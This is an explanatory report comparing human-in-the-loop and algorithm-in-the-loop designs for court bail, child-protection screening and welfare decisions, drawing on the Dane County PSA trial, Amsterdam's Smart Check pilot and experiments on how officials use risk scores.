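# Human-in-the-loop and algorithm-in-the-loop designs for public decisions

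## The two designs and how they differ

Courts, child-protection services and benefits agencies decide very large numbers of individual cases, and many now use statistical models to help. These models use recorded facts about a person, such as age, past arrests or earlier reports to the agency, to estimate how likely a specified outcome is. This estimate is called a risk score. An agency may also attach a rule to the score, such as "investigate anything above 17", which turns it into a recommendation. In most of these systems, a public employee such as a judge, caseworker or claims examiner still decides or reviews the case. This report calls all such employees officials. An override is an official's departure from the model's recommendation.

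The models are often simple. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that most current risk tools use older statistical methods. They found only one working example of advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

An official and a model can share the work in two basic ways. In a human-in-the-loop design, the model's output is the default, and a person approves it, corrects it or can stop it. In an algorithm-in-the-loop design, a person makes the decision, and the model's output informs or checks it. For example, when a benefits office receives a claim under the first design, the software marks it "refuse" and an examiner responds to that mark. Under the second, the claim reaches the examiner undecided, with the software's estimate included among the papers in the file.

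### Default, last word and order

The terms are used inconsistently, so it is safer to compare designs by how the procedure runs, starting with what happens to a case if the official does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a gate, where a refusal letter goes out only after the examiner signs, from a switch, where it goes out on a set date unless the examiner objects. Older scales of automation put these one step apart, although the official's inaction stops the letter in the first case and lets it go out in the second. Both are human-in-the-loop designs in the sense above, because the model proposes the course and the official reacts to it. Baum and Laux, however, reserve "in the loop" for the gate and call the switch "on the loop". By their test, a judge who sets bail after glancing at a risk score is also in the loop, since no decision comes out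 without the judge.

Who has the last word is a weaker test of which design is in use, because on paper the official usually has it under either one. It still matters a good deal to the policymakers who choose the algorithm. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) considers an employment service whose software predicts job seekers' prospects and recommends support such as a training course, while a caseworker makes the final choice. If nothing limits the caseworkers, policymakers have no control over which goals the algorithm ends up serving. Even if caseworkers may change only a small share of recommendations, policymakers who don't account for those changes when choosing an algorithm can pick the wrong one by their own standards.

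An official who reads the algorithm's score before the file may form a different view from one who reads it afterwards, even if both have the same powers. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, ask whether the machine's suggestion comes before or after the person's contribution, and whether the machine acts unless someone halts it. They would drop the loop metaphor. It came from remote control of machinery, where signals run from sensor to controller and instructions run back. They argue that a decision about a person has no such return path, and that the comforting phrase hides what the human involved actually does. Their complaint is fair, and the remedy is to state each time what happens by default, who has the final say, and in what order the person and the machine contribute.

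### Where the terms come from

Ben Green and Yiling Chen proposed the term "algorithm-in-the-loop" in its present sense in *Disparate Interactions* (2019), after an online experiment in which lay people predicted how defendants would behave, some of them shown a risk score. They contrasted it with "human-in-the-loop", which computer scientists then used for systems that rely on human labour, such as labelling photographs, to fill gaps in what the software can do. In bail cases, by contrast, the court makes the decision and the algorithm is meant to improve it.

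The change of label shifts what one measures from the risk tool's own accuracy to the official's decisions. Green and Chen's second 2019 paper, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, sets out what people working with an algorithm ought to achieve. They should predict more accurately than they would alone, judge their own and the algorithm's accuracy well enough to rely on it when they should, and treat people without bias by race or gender. Green and Chen's short summary for a computer-science audience, *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2020), makes the human's decision "the primary outcome of interest". Even an official's accuracy may be too narrow a target. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) points out that many public decisions balance risk against other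 goals, so a better prediction of risk need not produce a better decision.

The older meaning is still in use. *A Survey of Human-in-the-loop for Machine Learning* (2021) treats the human in the loop as someone who supplies training data and knowledge to make a model accurate at low cost. That person may never see a real claimant's case. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to three fields: aviation, where a person must prevent unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where a person authorises consequential acts; and machine learning, where people's responses become training material. An agency that promises a "human in the loop" could mean any of these.

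Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, divide systems by who is in control, which produces nearly the same division as Green and Chen's. Their human-in-the-loop example is a video recommender that takes corrections from people but chooses the videos itself. In their AI-in-the-loop example, a doctor prescribes oral steroids to a diabetic patient with a knee injury. The software flags the diabetes, and the doctor either changes the prescription or explains why pain relief matters more. They also offer a test, which is whether the activity would still exist without the model. Bail hearings would, because they were held long before risk scores were introduced.

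### Three settings

In a US bail hearing, a judge decides whether a person under arrest goes free until trial, and on what conditions. Many courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). APPR, the project that publishes the tool, explains in *How the PSA Works* that it uses nine factors to estimate three risks: that the defendant will miss a court date, that police will arrest them again before trial, and that they will do so for a violent offence. The judge sees scores from 1 to 6 for the first two and a flag for the third, according to APPR's *The Public Safety Assessment* (2021). A local table, the release conditions matrix, then turns the scores into proposed conditions. APPR (2022) instructs courts never to put detention or money bail in that table, so where a court complies, the tool can recommend closer supervision but not jail. A judge who jails someone who would have returned to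 court takes away the liberty, and perhaps the job, of a person no court has convicted, while someone released by mistake may miss a hearing or commit a crime against a new victim.

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool combines both designs. Since 2016, call screeners and their supervisors in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used its score from 1 to 20 when deciding which reports of possible neglect to investigate. The score estimates the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). If the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the household, the software sets the decision to "investigate". If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, it sets the decision to "do not investigate". Supervisors can override both settings and regularly do, so the design for these reports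 is human-in-the-loop. For the remaining reports, the design is algorithm-in-the-loop, and the screener sees the score but no default.

A screening error either puts a family through an unnecessary and intrusive investigation or leaves a child in danger. The county says that before it introduced the tool, screeners sent almost half of the lowest-risk cases to investigation and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. "Risk" here appears to mean the model's own estimate. If so, the figures measure how often screeners disagreed with the model, which is not quite the same as how often they were wrong.

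The third setting is disability benefits. An examiner at a state agency makes the first decision on a US Social Security disability claim, and a claimant who is refused can eventually appeal to an administrative law judge. A model here would most naturally estimate how likely the claim is to succeed on full review. A wrong refusal leaves a person who cannot work with no income, sometimes through a long appeal. A wrong award spends public money on someone who does not qualify, and the agency may later demand it back.

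In all three settings, the outcome the model predicts depends partly on what an official does. The PSA counts a missed hearing only if the court responds with a warrant or a similar measure, and a new arrest requires a police officer to make it. A child's removal requires a judge's order, and a successful claim requires approval from an examiner or a judge. The wording used to describe a model can obscure this. The county's current page on the *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* refers to the likelihood that a child experiences "harm", while the 2024 account refers to removal. A family might well dispute that removal is a measure of harm.

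### Competition, cooperation and four arrangements

An official and a model can compete or cooperate. When they compete, each assesses the same case separately and someone compares the results. When they cooperate, the official uses the model's output to help make a judgement, or the model does part of the work.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make a related distinction between research that pits machine against judge and research on judges who receive machine advice, and their notation shows why either design might be worth trying. The model predicts from recorded facts, X. The judge also knows facts that no database holds, U, such as signs of remorse, but is affected by noise, ε, such as fatigue or a defendant's manner. Knowing U gives the judge an advantage over the model, which has the advantage of being free from ε. Competition keeps the two judgements separate, so a disagreement is informative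 because it may come from U, ε, or a flaw in the model. That information is harder to recover once the official has read the score. Baum and Laux similarly distinguish people who form a judgement independently of a system from people who form it through the system. Two officials with identical powers can differ in this way, and much of an official's value as a check depends on whether they judge independently.

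Four arrangements cover most of the practical choices.

| Arrangement | What the official has seen when first judging | What happens next | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output first | The file and the model's output | The official decides with both in view | Cooperation |
| Official first | The file only | The official records a provisional view, sees the output, and may revise | Competition, then cooperation |
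| Model as checker | The file only | The model tests a draft or finished decision and raises a query if something looks wrong | Usually competition |
| Divided caseload | The file, for the official's share of cases | The model handles some cases and officials handle the rest | Cooperation |

*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) calls the top two arrangements "AI-first" and "human-first" workflows. The doctor with the diabetic patient is an example of the model as checker. The same arrangement can be used in either design. When the model's output is shown first, it may be the default decision, as it is for Allegheny's highest scores, or it may be only a number for the person to consider while the decision is still open.

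### Errors, thresholds and calibration

Suppose a court releases 1,000 defendants, and a model has given each of them a risk score for missing a hearing. (The figures are invented.)

| Risk score | Defendants | Miss a hearing | Appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 20% | 300 | 60 | 240 |
| 5% | 600 | 30 | 570 |

These scores are perfectly calibrated, so among people with a score of 20%, exactly 20% miss a hearing. To turn scores into recommendations, the court needs a threshold, the score at which the model starts to flag people for, say, close supervision. At a threshold of 40%, the model flags 100 people. Fifty of them would have appeared anyway (false positives), and another 90 people miss a hearing without being flagged (false negatives). Lowering the threshold to 15% with the same model reduces the false negatives from 90 to 30 but raises the false positives from 50 to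 290.

Choosing between those thresholds takes more than statistics. If a person's chance of missing a hearing is p, a flag is worthwhile only when p × (harm of a false negative) exceeds (1 − p) × (harm of a false positive). For the group at 20%, a missed hearing must be more than four times as bad as needless supervision. Someone has to judge whether it is, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi rightly call the choice of threshold normative. Counting correct predictions does not help, because the 40% threshold and a rule that flags nobody both get 860 of the 1,000 right.

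For this reason, researchers often compare tools by the area under the curve (AUC), which needs no threshold. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who misses a hearing has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who appears, with ties counting as half. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The invented model gets about 0.76, slightly better than the 0.64 to 0.73 that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report from a review of six real pretrial tools. A real court's table would be missing some outcomes, because nobody learns whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have appeared. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

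Suppose a defendant in the 50% group has a high score because of two missed hearings, but the file shows that the defendant was in hospital on both dates. A judge who still orders close supervision because of the score shows automation bias, which means following a machine's output when other available information shows it to be wrong. Green and Chen, drawing on earlier psychology, divide such errors into omission, where people fail to notice that the system has gone wrong, and commission, where they follow it without weighing evidence against it.

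The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, which *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) describes as avoiding an algorithm's recommendation in favour of human judgement even when the algorithm performs better. Suppose a defendant with a score of 5% misses a hearing, and the judge stops consulting the scores and relies on less accurate impressions. One missed hearing is no evidence against the model, since a score of 5% means that about 30 people in that group of 600 were expected to miss one. But people forgive such errors less readily in an algorithm than in another person.

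A count of overrides is not enough to tell whether staff rely too much on a model or are too averse to it. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff followed the automatic "investigate" setting in 61% of cases between December 2016 and November 2018. In the other 39%, screeners may have been averse to the model, or they may have had information about the family that it lacked.

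## Comparing official, model and the two together before adoption

Before adopting a model, an agency can compare decisions made by officials alone, by the model alone, and by officials who see the model's output. It can learn more from this than from counting overrides. A good result in one comparison does not guarantee a good result in the others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a tool may predict risk fairly well and still do worse than judges, and that even a tool that does better than judges may not improve their decisions, since judges can disregard it.

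### Better than the official, or better than both

The easier test is whether officials decide better with the model than without it. Complementarity is a harder test, because the official and model together must do better than either does alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) illustrates the difference with an earlier experiment that used the same procedure for several tasks. The figures below are the shares of correct answers in two of those tasks.

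| Task | People alone | Model alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The model helped people in both tasks, but only the bird task showed complementarity, meaning that people and the model together were more accurate than either alone. In the hotel review task, the model alone was more accurate than people using it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the model than people who are bad at it.

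A meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 covers 370 comparisons of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports each result as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. A g of 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The shortfall was slightly larger (−0.27) in tasks where people chose among fixed options, as a judge or claims examiner usually does. Where people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both (0.46), but where the AI beat people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

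In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the findings apply directly to algorithm-in-the-loop designs. They apply less directly to courts, because many participants were students or paid online workers and the researchers scored only what they could measure.

More capable AI has not removed the shortfall. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for studies and extract the data. It again found that people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never measured the AI by itself. An agency that doesn't test its model alone won't know whether its officials raise or lower the model's accuracy. Some studies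 differ from the average. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o, now an old model, outperformed GPT-4o alone.

Part of the shortfall may come from how researchers run these experiments. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten had told any participants whether their answers were right. Where people saw the AI's explanations but got no such feedback, the human and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). Where people had both explanations and feedback, the pair tended to do better (0.30), although the uncertainty range included zero. None of the studies varied feedback deliberately, so something else about them could explain the difference. If feedback does matter, bail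 is a poor setting for learning when to trust a model, because a judge may hear months later, if at all, that a defendant missed a hearing, and can't learn what a jailed defendant would have done.

Whether a public agency should insist on complementarity depends on the law. If an official must make the decision, the agency cannot use the model alone, and it can reasonably adopt a tool that helps officials even if the tool would be more accurate by itself. Comparing the model alone with the official and model together then shows how much accuracy the agency loses by keeping the decision with a person. The agency may have good reasons to accept that loss, such as the official's duty to hear the claimant, but it should know how large the loss is.

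### Outcomes that nobody sees

Researchers can check every answer in experiments with bird pictures, but courts can't observe whether a detained defendant would have appeared if released. Suppose judges release 70 of 100 defendants and 14 of the 70 fail to appear, a failure rate of 20%. Nobody knows how many of the other 30 would have appeared. If the court had released everyone, the failure rate would have been 14% if all 30 appeared and 44% if none did. The records can't narrow that range, because the judges' decisions determined which outcomes anyone saw. This is the selective labels problem introduced above.

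In every comparison between a model and a judge, there is no outcome to check the model against when it would have released someone the judge jailed. Court records also reveal which defendants were wrongly released but not which were needlessly jailed, and the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* warns that this imbalance may make decision-makers harsher. In benefit checks, by contrast, the agency finds out whether a claim was sound by investigating it, so it learns little about the people it leaves alone.

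Researchers can avoid part of the problem where some judges are more lenient than others. In an invented example, lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of those released miss a hearing. Stricter judges in the same court release 80, and 14 miss one. If the court assigns cases roughly at random, both sets of judges see similar defendants. A researcher can start with the 90 released by the lenient judges, whose outcomes are all on record, and use the model to pick ten of them to jail. If seven of those ten missed a hearing, the model's 80 releases contain 11 failures, three fewer than the stricter judges' 80. The researcher doesn't have to guess what a jailed person would have done. However, the lenient judges may have used facts missing from the data when they chose their 90, so the model's result may partly reflect their judgement.

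Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used differences in leniency in this way to compare a machine-learning model with New York City judges. Their model was a series of decision trees, each built to correct the errors of those before it. In their simulations, the model's choices reduced what the paper counts as crime by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime.

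Those large gains come from comparing the model with judges. No judge in the study saw the model's output, so the simulation doesn't show what would happen if judges used it. Some of the apparent gain could also reflect a difference in aims. A judge who jails a defendant with a low risk of missing a hearing may be worried about violence, but that decision would count as a mistake if judged only by the risk of a missed hearing. Kleinberg and colleagues tested several such possibilities and still found gains, but a county that wants to know whether the tool would improve its judges' decisions needs to test it with those judges.

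### Randomising the advice

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for comparing the official, the model and the two together. The court computes a recommendation for every case and randomly chooses which recommendations the judge sees. The judge decides every case, so the method works where the law forbids a machine to decide. Researchers then follow the people the judge released without bail.

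The false negatives here are missed failures, people who fail after release, and the false positives are cases of needless bail. Only missed failures are on record, but the difference in needless bail between the two groups can be calculated. Because the court drew lots, both groups should contain the same number of people per 100, N, who would behave if released. Each of these people was either released and counted or given bail needlessly, so needless bail per 100 is N minus the number released who behaved. N is unknown, but it cancels out when one group's total is subtracted from the other's.

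Here is an invented example, per 100 cases.

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released and behaved | 60 | 63 |
| Released and failed (missed failures) | 15 | 12 |
| Given bail, outcome unseen | 25 | 25 |
| Needless bail | N − 60 | N − 63 |
| All errors | N − 45 | N − 51 |

The advice removes six errors per 100: three missed failures and three cases of needless bail. N could be from 63 to 85, so the judge working alone makes between 18 and 40 errors. The method can't narrow that range, but it can establish the reduction of six, which is the figure a court needs when deciding whether to provide the advice.

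Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in an earlier version of the paper, write the cancelling step as

FP(with) − FP(without) = TN(without) − TN(with),

where FP is the proportion of needless bail and TN the proportion released who behaved. (The journal version prints the right-hand side the wrong way round, although its final theorem is correct.) They also let the two errors count differently. If needless bail is w times as bad as a missed failure, the saving in the example is 3 + 3w, which is positive for any w. Suppose instead that the advice made the judge stricter, with 57 released who behave and 12 who fail. There would be three fewer missed failures and three more cases of needless bail, and the advice would be worth having only if w were below 1.

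The cancellation requires that the advice affect a defendant's behaviour only through the judge's decision. If a judge tells a defendant that the tool predicts they won't return to court, and this prompts them to return, N is no longer the same in both groups. The judge's decision in one case also mustn't depend on whether earlier cases came with advice. If a judge learns from the scores and applies that knowledge to cases without advice, the comparison will understate the tool's effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues reduce that risk by using only each person's first arrest in the data.

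The same trial also gives a partial answer about the model alone, though the model never decides a case. Judge and model make the same errors when they agree, so those errors cancel in the comparison. When the judge released someone for whom the model recommended bail, the outcome is on record. The only missing outcomes that matter are for people the judge required to post bail and the model would have released. Assuming the best about all of them, and then the worst, gives a range for the difference between model and judge. The range is narrower when the two agree more often.

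The method can be used outside bail decisions. Researchers in Colorado have run a randomised trial of a risk score in child protection, described under "Finding out whether overrides help".

### The Dane County bail trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to their own trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, a court commissioner acting as the judge chooses between cash bail and a signature bond (release on a promise to return). From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioner received the PSA's scores and a recommendation in a randomly chosen half of cases. The recommendations in the county's table could include cash bail, an option that APPR tells courts to leave out in its later guidance.

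The published analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. The 2024 version reports how often the judge's decision matched the recommendation.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge chose a signature bond, tool cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge chose cash bail, tool a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
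| All disagreements | 30.1% | 24.5% |

When the judge saw the recommendation, disagreement fell by 5.6 percentage points. The judge set bail about 25% of the time either way, so the recommendation mainly changed who got it. The judge's error rate did not change significantly. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found little to gain from showing the recommendation only in some cases. The best rule they found, which provides it only when the scores are high and the tool also flags violence, would remove about one error per 100 cases.

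In a trial of this size, a result that is "not significant" doesn't show that there was no improvement. In the invented example above, a simple comparison of averages across 1,891 cases has a margin of error of about six and a half errors per 100, so it could easily miss a real reduction of six. Having the customary 80% chance of detecting a reduction of three would require roughly 18,000 cases, more than many counties could enrol. Adjusting for facts about each case would help somewhat. The Dane County result therefore rules out a dramatic improvement but not a small one. The disagreement table also suggests that any improvement is small, because advice that shifts only about six decisions in 100 towards the tool can remove few errors.

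The recommendation alone did worse than the judge, chiefly because it would have imposed more needless bail. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in 25%. When the outcome is a new arrest, the data show that the judge did better if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed arrest. Below that threshold, they don't show which did better. In the 2024 version, the threshold for new violent arrests is only 0.35. Such arrests followed in 5% of cases, so almost any extra bail meant to prevent one falls on someone who would not have committed the offence.

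Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, and prompted it to choose between bail and release. It too would have imposed more needless bail than the judge. That result is now mainly of historical interest, since current models are far stronger. But a stronger model would still have only the PSA's few facts about the defendant, and the instructions were to set bail if the risks were "too high", with no definition of how high that was. The trial's data are public and the method can score any rule that uses recorded facts, so a court could run this comparison on a newer model before any judge saw its output.

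The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), covers what happened to people rather than the classification errors examined in the journal paper. Commissioners moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among defendants with a score of 5 out of 6 for new arrests, for example, the share given a signature bond fell from 58% to 45%. But 28% of people whose cases came with the PSA had a new arrest, against 27% of the others, a difference well within chance. Missed hearings, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

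Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. First, the PSA separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly in Dane County, where defendants with very different scores missed hearings at similar rates. Second, bail seems to have made little difference to behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave after a signature bond but not after bail, and that the rest would behave the same way under either. If that is right, even perfect predictions could have prevented little crime. The error counts above are also limited, because they treat bail as correct for anyone who would have failed on a signature bond, including people who would have failed with bail too.

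Griffin and colleagues say that prosecutors and defence lawyers also saw the score. This does not undermine the method if they used it only to argue before the commissioner. But if a defence lawyer warned a high-scoring client to turn up in court, that would have changed the client's behaviour directly, and the unseen outcomes would no longer cancel exactly.

The county made the PSA routine before it had these results. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that from January 2020 the county would supply the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody. The county heard the final results four years later, and the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* still describes the PSA as a tool that commissioners may use. Keeping it is defensible, since the trial found no harm. But to guard against making a tool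 routine before knowing whether it works, an agency can write down, before a trial starts, what result would make it drop the tool.

### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Amsterdam did drop its tool, Smart Check, which it had built to pick out welfare applications that merited an investigation, a job caseworkers had done by hand. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them ending in rejection, and no bias against vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the project, based on the city's code, documents and test results.

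The model used 15 facts about each application and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. According to the City of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, an enforcement employee checked the model's label. A flag did not automatically lead to refusal, but the applicant could still face demands for bank statements or a home visit.

Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had staff re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This sensible, inexpensive check revealed that the model wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch nationality, but only 13.7% of those with it. The caseworkers had different biases. They were more likely to investigate women wrongly than men, and apparently less likely to investigate non-Dutch applicants wrongly than Dutch ones. After the city reweighted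 the training data, the model's gap by nationality largely disappeared.

The finding of bias depended on the measure. Of the people the original model flagged, 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the others were flagged wrongly, so by that measure the model was worse for Dutch applicants. The city instead compared the percentage of each whole group that was wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

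In the live pilot in the summer of 2023, the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The number of investigations mostly rose, while the chance that one would find something barely changed. In November the city announced that it would shelve the project.

Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low. More than half of the applications in the training data were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of welfare recipients. A model trained on the first group will tend to overestimate risk in the second. Raising the threshold could have fixed the number of flags, but it is not clear that it would have fixed the new pattern of bias.

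The label is another weakness, because it recorded the opinions of past investigators, who the city admitted had applied it subjectively. A model that copied those labels perfectly would also copy the investigators' mistakes. The pilot also had no comparison group. Smart Check replaced the caseworkers' screening entirely, so the city could not check whether caseworkers would have done better or worse with that summer's applications. It could have made this comparison by leaving a random third of the applications with caseworkers.

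### Why the results differ

The model appeared to do well in the New York study and badly in the Dane County trial, but the two made different comparisons. Kleinberg and colleagues compared the model and judges at the same release rate, so the model could do better only by making better choices about whom to jail. In Dane County, the recommendation used its own threshold, which was stricter than the judge's. A score can rank defendants well and still produce bad recommendations if the table that converts scores into recommendations calls for bail too often. The Dane County score also ranked people poorly, so the threshold can't fully explain the result. A test before adoption should report ranking and threshold separately, because fixing the threshold requires a different table, while fixing the ranking requires a different model.

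The models also differed, since Kleinberg and colleagues could fit theirs closely to one city's records, while the PSA applies the same nine factors everywhere. Neither model had the facts that a judge picks up in the courtroom. The laboratory studies mostly showed people and AI the same material, which removes one of an official's main advantages. An agency whose officials interview claimants or visit homes should therefore hesitate to apply the meta-analysis's average to itself.

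Even an accurate model reduces missed hearings only if the judge changes some decisions, those changes are the right ones, and the new decisions alter what defendants do. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed the first step, because in their simulation the model's predictions determine the decisions. In Dane County, judges' decisions changed only a little, and the changes may have had almost no effect on what defendants did. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the wider literature that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, as one would expect if at least one of these steps usually fails.

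An agency can test the model in stages, starting with the easiest. It can score past cases to see how well the model ranks people, taking into account whose outcomes are missing. It can then run the model on new cases without showing officials the output, to see whether the threshold suits the people who apply and how often officials disagree with the model. If officials already agree with it in 95% of cases, showing them its output can't change much, and the agency may decide to stop there. If they disagree often, it is worth randomising whether officials see the model's advice. The best time to do that is the first year of use, when some cases can still go through the old procedure without taking away a tool that officials already rely on.

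## Choosing who judges first and what the model shows

An agency that gives officials a model's output has to choose when and how to show it. Officials might see a number alone, a number with reasons, or a proposed decision already entered on the form. In *Principles and Limits*, Green and Chen ran an experiment comparing several of these options. They used the same model throughout, so any difference in results came from the procedure.

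### Six ways to use the same score

Green and Chen built one model for bail and one for loans. The bail model estimated the chance that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial. It used age, type of offence, past arrests, past convictions and any earlier failure to appear. Its AUC was 0.66, about the same as tools used in real courts. The loan model estimated the chance of default.

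In March 2019, Green and Chen recruited 1,156 people online for the bail task and 732 for the loan task. They randomly assigned each participant to one of six procedures. Each participant read short profiles of 40 defendants or borrowers and estimated each one's risk, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The bail profiles included race and gender, which the model did not use, because a judge would normally know both.

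| Procedure | What the participant saw and did |
|---|---|
| Unaided | Read the profile and gave an estimate |
| Score shown | Read the profile with the model's estimate beside it |
| Default | Same, with the model's estimate already selected as the answer |
| Judge first | Gave an estimate from the profile, then saw the model's and answered again |
| Explanation | Saw the model's estimate and the facts that pushed it up or down |
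| Feedback | Saw the model's estimate, answered, then learned what really happened |

They marked each answer with a version of the Brier score,

accuracy = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the person missed court, was rearrested or defaulted, and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 30% earns 0.91 if nothing goes wrong and 0.51 if something does. Participants earned more for higher marks, and under this formula the best strategy is to give one's honest estimate.

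To compare procedures, Green and Chen calculated the gain from each,

gain = (A − U) / (M − U),

where A is average accuracy under the procedure, U is average accuracy unaided, and M is the model's accuracy by itself. A gain of 0 means that people did no better than they would have done alone, and a gain of 1 means that they matched the model.

| | Bail: accuracy | Bail: gain | Loans: accuracy | Loans: gain |
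|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 0.750 | 0 | 0.757 | 0 |
| Feedback | 0.751 | 0.011 | 0.779 | 0.327 |
| Score shown | 0.774 | 0.464 | 0.802 | 0.682 |
| Judge first | 0.782 | 0.603 | 0.813 | 0.821 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 1 | 0.823 | 1 |

(Because of rounding, the gains don't follow exactly from the accuracy figures.)

In both tasks, people did best when they made their own judgment before seeing the model's score, but only slightly better than when they were just shown the score. On bail, the difference was about as large as the gain from making the model 0.9% more accurate. People performed worse than the model alone under every procedure.

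Neither the default nor the explanations made a significant difference compared with simply showing the score. Participants could change the default answer with a click and without giving a reason, so the result is weak evidence about a default such as Allegheny County's, which a supervisor has to override. The explanations listed facts on both sides, much like arguments for and against, but participants still saw the model's score. An agency could instead withhold the score and give officials only the considerations on each side, which this experiment did not test.

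Feedback did worst, apparently because people drew the wrong lesson from it. A defendant either returns to court or doesn't, so the feedback was always 0% or 100%, and participants began to give more extreme answers. On bail, 43% of first answers matched the model's estimate, but only 26% of later ones did. This seems to conflict with Berger and colleagues' suggestion that feedback helps people work with AI, possibly because many of the tasks they reviewed had a right answer that a careful person could find. A single defendant's behaviour is very little evidence of whether 30% was a good estimate. A court that wants to give judges feedback would do better to tell them what happened to the last hundred people with a similar score.

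### Accuracy without reliability or fairness

Green and Chen assessed the results against their three principles. Every procedure except feedback reliably met the accuracy principle, because people did better than they would have alone.

None met the reliability principle, which is that people should know when to rely on the model. More confident participants were no more accurate than others, and in two of the loan groups they were less accurate. Participants relied more on the model when its estimates turned out to be more accurate only if they were given explanations on the loan task. Those given explanations on the bail task relied on the model less when its estimates turned out to be more accurate.

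The test was hard because participants, unlike a real judge, had little information they could use to catch the model's mistakes. They saw the same facts as the model, plus race and gender in the bail task.

To test fairness, Green and Chen measured how far the model moved each person's estimate:

influence = (p − b) / (r − b),

where p is the participant's final estimate, r is the model's, and b is an estimate made without the model. Suppose people working unaided put a defendant's risk at 40% on average, the model says 60%, and a participant who sees the model's figure answers 50%. The influence is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5, so the participant has given equal weight to the two. A participant who ignores the model has an influence of 0, and one who copies it has an influence of 1.

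When the model's estimate was higher than the unaided one and participants saw it without judging first, it had much more influence on their estimates for Black defendants (0.50 on average) than for white defendants (0.12). Among participants who judged first, the gap was 0.07 instead of 0.38.

That comparison makes judging first look better than it is, or at least makes the result harder to interpret, because b is the participant's own initial estimate for people who judged first and other people's average estimate for everyone else. Suppose a participant first says 30%, sees the model's 60%, and moves to 40%, and that other people's average estimate is also 40%. The model's influence is a third when measured from the participant's initial estimate, but zero when measured from the average.

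Green and Chen's other measure avoids the problem because it uses only the difference between participants' final answers and the model's. When participants saw the score without judging first, their departures from it were 2.3 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white ones. When they judged first, the difference was 0.6 points. Judging first therefore probably reduces the disparity, although some remained on the influence measure.

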